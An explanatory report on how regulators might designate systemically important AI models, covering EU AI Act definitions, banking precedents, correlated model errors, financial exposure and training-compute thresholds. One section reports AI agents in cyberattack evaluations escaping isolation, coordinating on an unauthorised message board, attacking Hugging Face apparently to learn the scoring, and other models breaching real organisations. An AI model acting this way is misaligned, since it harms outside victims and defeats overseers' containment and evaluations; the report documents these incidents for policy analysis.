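# Systemically important AI models: how to designate them and what safety requirements to agree on

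## What "systemically important" means for an AI model

A systemically important AI model is one whose failure, withdrawal or misuse could seriously harm markets or society well beyond its own users. The phrase comes from banking, where supervisors apply it to institutions whose collapse would spread to others. No jurisdiction appears to have a legal category with exactly that name. The closest are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's 2024 AI Act and the categories in US state laws on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Designation under these laws, whether by official decision or automatic legal presumption, subjects a model or company to extra requirements.

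### Models, developers and training compute

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as an architecture and its parameters, the numerical values set by training. A system is the model plus an interface and other components. ChatGPT is a system, though people often use the product's name for the model inside it, which in early 2023 was GPT-3.5. The distinction can determine what a regulator's order achieves. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT that year over the handling of personal data in training, and the service returned after its developer, OpenAI, added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

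A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many products. The company that trains a model and makes it available is its developer. EU law uses the word "provider", which also covers a company that commissions a model from someone else and markets it under its own name. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model, and whether it operates from inside or outside the EU.

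Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. The AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from certain paperwork, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the exemption ends once a model falls into the systemic-risk category.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that performed 10^15 of them a second would need a little over three years to reach 10^23. The European Commission, the EU's executive, favours this measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied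 by the number of training examples, so one figure captures both. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at ten times that figure. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

### The banking origin of the term

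In 2008 the US government intervened when several large financial firms nearly collapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* describes firms as "too big to fail" when policymakers judge that their failure would disrupt the whole financial system unacceptably. Also in 2008, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for work to define such firms. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, defined systemically important institutions as those whose disorderly failure would significantly disrupt the wider financial system and the economy "because of their size, complexity and systemic interconnectedness". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014) quotes this definition.

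Financial regulators found the concept of systemic importance easier to state than to apply. A background paper to the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions* (2009) reports that, in a survey of national authorities, six countries preferred not to rank the factors that make an institution systemic. They cited the lack of formal definitions and said that systemic importance depends on the state of the financial system at the time. A bank that could close without disrupting others in a good year might bring them down in a panic. An authority for AI would face the same difficulty, with far less history to go on. Banking supervisors eventually combined numerical indicators with judgement. The Congressional Research Service lists the criteria for the largest global banks as size, interconnectedness, available substitutes, cross-border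 activity and complexity.

These criteria measure how a bank's failure would affect everyone else, not how dangerous its products are. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the same idea through the academic literature. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, refers to breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts.

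### Dependence and capability

People who call an AI model systemic may mean, as in banking, that a great many users depend on it and could not replace it quickly or cheaply. Economists call this difficulty of replacement low substitutability. They may instead mean that the model can cause, or help someone cause, harm at scale, even if hardly anyone uses it.

Many banks can depend on a model that is not unusually capable, as a hypothetical Model A shows (all its figures are invented). Its developer trained it with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it trails the best models on every test of dangerous ability. Forty of the hundred banks in one country use it to screen payments for fraud. If the developer withdrew it overnight, those banks would have to delay payments or let them through unchecked, and their customers would notice by morning.

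Suppose instead that a developer trains a model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gives access to thirty security researchers. Almost no one depends on this model, so switching it off would only deprive thirty people of a useful tool. But because of its capability, hospitals and power companies with no connection to the developer could lose their computer systems if a criminal group stole a copy.

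Hacker and colleagues make the same contrast more generally, warning that a rule based only on training compute may overlook smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch expensive models that society barely relies on. They also cite harm from models far from the frontier, such as image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people. That example complicates the capability sense a little, because it shows that a model can be harmful at scale without being advanced.

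The two properties interact. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes a 2023 study for the European Commission on Russian disinformation that treated severity as a product of how harmful the content was and how many people it reached. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to become systemic. Kutterer cautions that the measure cannot carry over directly, since a model's output does not go straight to the public as a social media post does, but the underlying trade-off seems sound. An authority still has to assess each property separately, because it can learn little from user numbers about whether a model can help build a weapon, and nothing from a laboratory test of weapons knowledge about whether forty banks depend on the model. The remedies also differ. An outage calls for notice periods and fallback arrangements,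 while a dangerous capability calls for testing, security and limits on access.

### How "systemic risk" entered the AI Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no category for systemic risk. It sorted uses of AI by risk and required little of suppliers of pre-trained models beyond cooperation with the companies that built products on them. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the law was still being negotiated. According to Kutterer, the European Parliament responded in June 2023 with a position that set requirements for foundation models, a term she uses interchangeably with general-purpose models. Spain, which then chaired the member states' side of the talks, made further proposals, and the provisional agreement of 8 December 2023 added systemic risk as a category.

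The negotiators took the AI Act's two-tier structure from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law sets general duties for all platforms and heavier ones, including the assessment of systemic risks, for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act likewise sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models in an upper tier. The developer's right to argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier came from the Digital Markets Act. Kutterer thinks that time pressure, the loud debate that year about existential risk from AI, and the parallel with content moderation probably all shaped the result.

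The meaning of "systemic" has changed. Financial regulators used it to describe interconnection, the platform law tied it to audience size, and the AI Act ties it chiefly to how capable a model is.

### The definitions in Article 3

The Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, depend on one another. Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet several conditions:

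- It is specific to those high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

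A model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Kutterer calls the definitions tautological. A capability is high-impact if the most advanced models have it, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model presents systemic risk if it has those capabilities. These circular definitions don't require anyone to show that a particular model could cause a particular harm.

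Hacker and colleagues point out that if high-impact capabilities are enough for classification, any model among the most advanced counts as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails prevent it from doing systemic harm. They argue that the Act should be read as also requiring a risk that satisfies the full definition in Article 3(65). Under the European Commission's stricter guidelines, a developer may try to show that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but may not rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks, and the developer must keep assessing and reducing them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

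The critics have a good textual argument. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and excellent safeguards lower the probability. But the Commission's reading is more workable for supervision, because a developer's duty to test its safeguards and report when they fail comes from classification. If strong safeguards exempted a model, the models that look safest would leave supervision because of the claims that most need checking. Users may also be able to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Describing these models as having "potential" systemic risk would be more accurate, and much of the dispute is about the absence of that word.

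The requirement that a risk be "specific" to advanced capabilities is a more serious problem. Kutterer notes that when OpenAI published its account of GPT-4's risks in 2023, researchers had already identified most of them in smaller models. If "specific" means new, very few risks qualify. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The narrowest requires the whole type of risk to be peculiar to the most advanced models, which would exclude cyberattacks and disinformation because older models can assist with both. The widest covers any risk that arises from abilities advanced models have, such as writing text, even if lesser models share them. They would prefer something close to the widest reading but conclude that the law points to a middle one, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would then qualify if a frontier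 model gave an attacker much more assistance than an older one, but not if the danger were equally severe with both.

The definition compares models with one another, so the threshold also changes over time. The European Commission accepts this and says it has no fixed level of capability in mind. Hacker and colleagues object that a model can drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one, even if the model and its uses have not changed. The guidelines reduce this effect somewhat by comparing models when the developer notifies the Commission. Even so, a model that matches last year's frontier models could escape duties that those models had to meet.

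Their remaining complaint is that the term "Union market" may leave out grave harms, such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate, that don't show up in market figures. They suggest reading "market" broadly, as a space that law constructs and that includes fundamental rights, but concede that the wording does not settle the matter.

### Where dependence fits, and who else uses the vocabulary

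The Act gives some weight to dependence. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, treats systemic risks as growing with both capabilities and reach, and includes disruptions of critical sectors among them. *Recital 111* uses both senses of "systemic" in a single sentence. It starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, then would include a model with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

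It is uncertain whether Model A could enter this category. It does not match the most advanced models, so it would qualify only if the Commission decided that its impact was equivalent. The developer would argue that an outage at forty banks has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities and so cannot be a systemic risk under Article 3(65). The Act's code of practice offers little support for the opposing view. Hacker and colleagues report that its specified systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. All four concern what a model can do rather than what happens when it stops working.

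EU legislators and the legal scholars who study their work now use the vocabulary of banking, but in different ways. Hacker and colleagues draw directly on financial regulation to argue that the AI Act focuses too much on single models and too little on the connections between them. Other scholars they cite doubt that the comparison with finance has much content yet. They think the label reflects precaution under uncertainty more than an identified threat to the stability of a defined system.

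The legal categories overlap only partly. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) compares the EU's category with the "dual-use foundation models" of a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. Both were aimed at powerful models that might endanger security or public health, but the US compute threshold was ten times higher. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been presumed to fall in the EU's category but would have been below the US threshold. US state laws, which remain in force, place their duties on large developers, so the size of the company can matter as well as the model.

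An authority that wanted to designate systemically important models would therefore first have to work out how harm from the failure or misuse of one model could spread. It would then be able to choose what to measure: training compute and company size, capability, or reach and dependence. Next, it would need a designation procedure that could withstand a challenge from the developer, then a set of safety requirements and a way to check that companies meet them. Finally, it would have to agree on those requirements with other governments, because developers sell the same models in many countries.

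## How the failure or misuse of one model can spread

There are four ways a problem with one model can affect people who have never used it. First, if the model stops working or its developer withdraws it, every service that calls it loses a function at once. Second, the model may make the same mistake at many firms. Third, someone may use it to attack others, or it may attack them without anyone's permission. Fourth, investors and lenders may lose money on the developer and then cut back their investment and lending elsewhere.

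Outages and unauthorised attacks have already happened. Researchers have measured errors that AI models share, but the evidence that these could cause many firms to fail at once comes from mathematical models. The collapse of a large AI developer has been described only in scenarios.

### Outage or withdrawal

Most companies that use a frontier model do not run it themselves. Their software sends requests over the internet to servers that the developer uses but a cloud company often owns, and other firms route and filter the traffic. A fault at any of these companies may prevent the software from getting an answer.

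Model A is the hypothetical model that forty banks use to screen payments for fraud (all figures invented). When it goes down, each bank's payment system waits a few seconds, then follows whatever rule its engineers wrote for outages. At the banks that delay unscreened payments, queues soon grow faster than staff can check them by hand. By the afternoon, companies still waiting for money delay paying their own suppliers. All forty banks are also looking for a replacement on the same day. A rival developer may not have the server capacity for all of them, and no bank can safely rely on a new model's fraud scores until it has tested them.

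On 18 November 2025, many users lost access to ChatGPT and Anthropic's rival service, Claude, at the same time. The cause was outside the models, at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. An oversized configuration file had crashed its traffic-handling software. The social network X also went down. Cloudflare reported that its network began to fail at 11:20 UTC, that most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and that all systems were working again by 17:06. People who turned to Claude as a backup for ChatGPT often found that it had failed too, because both services relied on Cloudflare.

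A withdrawal can do more damage than an outage because no engineer is working to reverse it. A developer might withdraw a model because it found a safety problem, because a regulator ordered it to, or because it is retiring an old version. The harm then depends mostly on how much notice users get. Developers may also shut down a service as a precaution. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the defensive shutdown of a shared service among events that could disrupt several financial institutions at once.

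How much damage an outage would do today depends on what firms use AI for. Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led a review of AI in retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) cites a survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. Mills reports that the most established uses are still internal, such as writing software and managing data. Losing a model for six hours would therefore slow down many firms' staff without stopping many customers' payments. But more than half of the firms surveyed are now testing or deploying agents, which are AI systems that take actions instead of only producing text. A firm would find it much harder to go an afternoon without an agent that initiates payments than without one that summarises documents.

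Cyber defence may create another dependence of this kind. The Bank of England notes that firms could come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. An outage during a wave of attacks would then remove many firms' defences.

### Correlated failure

In a correlated failure, many users fail at once and in the same way because they rely on the same or similar models. This can happen while the model is running normally. For example, an update might make Model A treat a new type of fraud as harmless, and all forty banks would start approving it on the same morning.

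A short calculation shows why this matters even if no single firm has become less reliable. Suppose that each of *n* firms fails with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between any two firms' failures. If *r* is 0, one firm's failure gives no information about another's. If *r* is 1, they always fail together. The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number of failures swings around that average, is:

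n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula adds two parts. Each firm contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), for a total of n p(1 − p). Each firm is also paired with each of the n − 1 others, and each pairing adds r p(1 − p).

The table applies this to ten firms that each have a 1% chance of failing. The middle column is based on a one-in-ten chance that a common cause decides all ten outcomes together, with the outcomes otherwise independent, which gives a correlation of 0.1.

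| Ten firms, each with a 1% chance of failing | Independent (r = 0) | Weakly linked (r = 0.1) | One shared fault (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.099 | 0.188 | 0.99 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 0.1% | 1% |

A supervisor who examined the firms one at a time would see no difference between the columns, because each firm's risk is 1% in all of them. In the shared-fault column, any failure leaves no healthy firm to take over the work, though the column might look safest because failures of any kind are nearly ten times rarer there. Even the weak link in the middle column raises the chance of total failure from practically zero to one in a thousand.

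Adding more firms does not solve the problem when their failures are correlated. If failures are independent, the share of firms that fail gets closer to 1% as the number of firms grows. But with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of that share (roughly how far it typically falls from its average) never drops below about three percentage points, however many firms there are.

#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

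One remedy is for firms to use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help by comparing the answers of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For comparison, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

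Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A bank that replaced a weak model with a strong one would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them might be mistakes its competitors were also making.

These figures cannot be used directly as *r* in the formula above, because Kim and colleagues measured agreement between wrong answers, while *r* describes failures of whole firms. Firms also add their own data, rules and human checks, which may catch an error before it does harm. The study does show that counting suppliers overstates diversity.

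#### Herding in financial markets

Mills raises the same concern about the whole financial system. He argues that if firms rely on similar models, datasets and infrastructure, they could behave alike and have common points of failure, and that a change in a widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets. Consumers' agents might add to this if enough people let them manage their savings, because the agents could move money continuously between banks to get better rates. Mills presents this as a theoretical possibility.

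His seven recommendations include more oversight of the system as a whole, AI tools to help supervisors spot patterns across firms, and a review of the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of the activities the FCA regulates. General-purpose chatbots currently fall outside it. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that the rules will have to evolve as firms come to rely on a few technology providers. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months.

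Two papers from 2026 try to model the danger mathematically. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, describe a market in which some investors use AI and others rely on human judgement. Everyone receives an imperfect estimate of what an asset is worth. Human investors' errors are independent of one another, but part of the error in the AI estimates is common to all AI systems. The paper also assumes a feedback loop in which AI predictions move prices and developers train the next systems on those prices.

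The central quantity, which Meng and Chen call the systemic risk coupling, is φρβ/λ′:

- φ is the share of institutions that use AI.
- ρ is how similar the AI systems' estimates are.
- β is the strength of the feedback loop.
- λ′ is how far trading moves the price.

The feedback loop multiplies losses in extreme events by 1/(1 − coupling). Without the loop, the coupling is zero, so shared errors make prices more volatile but do not multiply losses.

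Meng and Chen estimate the values from quarterly reports that 10,957 investment managers filed with the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. They put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. The coupling then falls between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They also looked for evidence to distinguish their explanation from the more familiar one, in which heavily indebted investors must sell at different speeds during a crisis. Returns among the other investors were spread 1.41 times as widely in stressed markets as in calm ones. For the AI group the ratio was 1.08, statistically indistinguishable from no change, as one would expect if these investors err together in both calm and stressed markets.

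There are good reasons not to rely on the 18% to 54% range. The value for φ comes from a trend toward similar holdings, which could have causes other than AI. Meng and Chen acknowledge that β is not a direct causal estimate and that quarterly data with few crises limit their test. They also describe a decline in λ as a loss of market depth, meaning the market's ability to absorb large trades, but their table of symbols defines λ as the inverse of depth, so a decline should mean a deeper market. The model is still useful as a list of conditions, since the amplification requires widespread adoption, similar systems and strong feedback all together.

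Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of agents built on one foundation model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary. For a single agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads, much as a bank estimates its expected loss on a loan. For the whole population, they prove that the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. This result is a more general version of the limit in the ten-firm calculation.

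Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents influence one another. If agents defer to what others are doing, one agent's mistake makes others more likely to repeat it, and the total harm exceeds what separate errors would cause. If they defer more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a shared fault. Dividing the agents into separate groups can slow the spread from one group to another, but only preventing the harmful action in advance or reducing dependence on the common model lowers the floor.

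This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action once an agent commits to it. The assumption is plausible for a payment that settles in a second, but much less so for a loan application that waits overnight for approval. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting them to real data the main open problem.

The Bank of England finds that trading firms currently use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work, not to trade without human involvement. To find out what might happen if firms let AI trade on its own, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers.

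### Misuse and unauthorised action

An attacker who uses a model to find a software flaw can exploit it wherever the software runs. If the attacker strikes a supplier, its customers lose service too, and some may disconnect from one another as a precaution. In some recent cases, AI agents carried out the attack during a test, without a person choosing the target.

#### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

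METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

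Several details of the attack matter for deciding which models to designate. A rule that applied only once a model had reached many users would have missed OpenAI's agents, which were not serving customers at the time. OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after the attack had ended, and only after the victim had gone public. The agents also did not act independently. They could communicate, and more than half of the 1,200 took part. If they had been isolated and each had a small chance of misbehaving, only a few might have done so. This gives some support to Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that agents influence one another, although one incident cannot show how often that would happen.

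Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had placed a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times also lists Meta among the companies whose new models have hacked other organisations.

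These cases show that an AI system can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, but they did not disrupt the wider economy. An authority should treat this kind of harm as observed and its spread through the financial system as hypothetical.

#### From one attack to a systemic event

The Bank of England sets out three such scenarios. They depend on how much further AI improves at attacking, how quickly criminals and hostile states get access to it, and how quickly firms learn to fix weaknesses.

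In the best case, defenders stay ahead, and the main burden is constant repair work. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well but smaller suppliers do not, so a breach at one supplier or in one widely used software component disrupts many firms at once. In the worst case, known weaknesses pile up faster than anyone can fix them. Attackers then hit several firms at once through the same weakness, and suppliers cannot help all their customers. The disruption spreads to payments, trading and settlement, and people begin to lose confidence even in institutions that nobody has attacked.

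Some evidence supports the steps leading to the worst case. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the latest models were the first to complete both of its simulated attacks on small company networks. No one was actively defending those networks, so the results do not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. Restricting access to the most capable models also gives limited protection, because criminals can bypass safeguards or steal a model's parameters, and open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months.

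Using AI to defend software also carries risks. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about twenty times its usual number. Each repair can break something else, particularly if engineers rush the testing. Firms that install the same faulty repair on the same day would suffer an outage without an attack, and the Bank of England expects more such errors in all three scenarios.

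#### Bailey's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, which the FSB published on 31 August 2026, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets everywhere. In its summary, the FSB (2026) calls this the most immediate concern about frontier AI.

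Bailey linked the threat to shared suppliers, warning about "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (Dayanc, 2026). According to the article in the Hindustan Times, he told financial institutions to prepare for disruption at several firms at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines.

Bailey also asked governments to make the safe release of models a priority, and wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models. Banks can improve their defences, but they can't control when a developer releases a model that is better at breaking them. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey as saying that the risks "will not respect national borders".

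The letter carries weight because it is the judgement of an official who sees confidential information from many supervisors, but it gives no estimate of how likely a system-wide event is.

### Financial exposure to AI companies

When officials ask whether AI has become "too big to fail", they usually mean the companies and the money invested in them. But a developer can become insolvent without its model failing, and vice versa.

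Suppose that the developer of Model A runs out of money (again, an invented case). An administrator could keep the servers running while looking for a buyer, since a model with forty paying banks may be the company's most valuable asset. The banks might notice only a new name on the invoice. The losses would fall on shareholders, lenders and the unpaid cloud company. Conversely, Model A could go down for a day while its developer remained highly profitable. If the developer had released the model with open weights, users with their own copies could keep running it even after the company had disappeared.

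Insolvency and loss of service are much harder to separate at a bank than at an AI developer. A bank's debts include the deposits that customers use to pay for things, so a bank that cannot meet its debts also stops providing its main service. An AI developer's insolvency causes an outage only if nobody pays to keep the model running. That could happen quickly with a frontier model, because the computing bill is large and the cloud company may also be in trouble.

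In August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI is becoming "too big to fail". He wanted policymakers to discuss the industry's effect on the whole economy and to compare the boom with earlier ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*). Large technology companies have committed to spend nearly $2.4 trillion on AI, and many of them also invest in one another. A chipmaker may invest in a developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products, which raises the chipmaker's sales and makes the developer's prospects look better. If the developer's income falls short of expectations, both companies suffer.

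The Bank of England reports that AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. It also reports that the index represents around half the value of the world's listed shares. A fall in AI share prices would therefore affect pension savers who have never chosen to invest in AI.

Borrowing is growing quickly from a low base. The five largest cloud and technology companies owed 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but accounted for more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. Some of the borrowing is done through separate legal entities, which makes it harder to see who would bear a loss. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it cannot house the latest chips.

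Bank of England staff modelled what would happen to the UK economy if investors lost faith in AI's profitability. In their scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from companies' higher borrowing costs and a little over a third from lower share prices.

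This would be a serious downturn, but its economic effects are no worse than those in earlier stress tests that UK banks withstood. The Bank of England concludes that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. But in the scenario, the markets for US and UK government debt continue to work well, and the Bank's staff accept that the consequences could be more significant if those markets came under pressure. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy both shares and government bonds, so losses on one could force them to sell the other. Bailey makes a similar point in a passage of his letter that Dayanc quotes, describing a shock that "could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities".

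On this evidence, calling any single AI developer "too big to fail" is an overstatement. The stronger concern is that many companies, lenders and investors have bet on the same forecast of demand for AI. Safety tests would not reveal an error in that forecast, which could be wrong even if every model worked as intended. Financial supervisors already have tools for this kind of risk, including stress tests, limits on borrowing and disclosure rules. An authority that designated models according to their developers' market value would duplicate that work and could miss a small company with a dangerous model. The authority would still need to know whether a developer could afford to keep an essential model running, because users could lose access to the model if the developer ran out of money.

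## Designating by training compute and company size

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Frontier AI laws in California and New York set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also consider the developer's revenue. These thresholds are a rough way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, using figures developers already have, and don't mark a point at which models suddenly become dangerous.

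### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve chips for them, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before the model exists and its capabilities can be tested. The AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the compute before the main training run starts.

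Compute also tracks capability, though the Act describes it only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

A high threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at its peak and about half that in practice. At the lower speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and 10^26 takes about 56 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the two training runs would cost about $11 million and $112 million, so a university group is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

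A developer also cannot lower its compute figure by avoiding tests that might reveal dangerous properties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. They criticize compute thresholds too, but on this point a compute threshold works better than one based on dangerous properties.

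### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

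Take a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU threshold and well below the Californian one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. Austria's regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

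Model A, the hypothetical model that forty banks use to screen payments, works differently (all its figures are invented). It has 1 trillion parameters, but they form separate groups, and a routing component switches on only a few groups for each token. Only 50 billion parameters are active at a time. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so N is the active number. With 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

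6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning after the main run adds 0.3 × 10^24, which gives Model A its total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Model A has more parameters than the dense model and was trained on more text, but needed only about a sixth of the compute. Entering all trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and put Model A above both thresholds instead of below both. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models. For other models, a developer can multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

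A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand H100 chips running for thirty days at half their peak speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model with a reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold. Adding 30% to Model A's estimate gives only 8.2 × 10^24, so Model A would still be below the threshold.

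### What counts as training

The formula covers the main training run, but the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines divide the main items as follows.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Safety tests and other evaluations |
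| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Training separate models that score the main model's answers |

Eleven days before the Commission published these rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked several of the same questions, including whether to count compute used for synthetic data, for techniques that fail, or for runs that crash and restart from an earlier point. They worried that each question has several reasonable answers, so two US states with the same threshold on paper could disagree about whether a model crosses it. The Commission's guidelines settle some of these points for the EU, but other regulators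 can settle them differently.

#### Later training by the same developer

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run begins as work on the same model, even after release. The compute used for this work therefore adds to the model's total. The developer of Model A could use another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP before reaching the EU threshold. A large programme of reinforcement learning next year could take the model past the threshold, even if customers saw only an update. For this reason, the Commission tells developers in its guidelines to keep monitoring the total.

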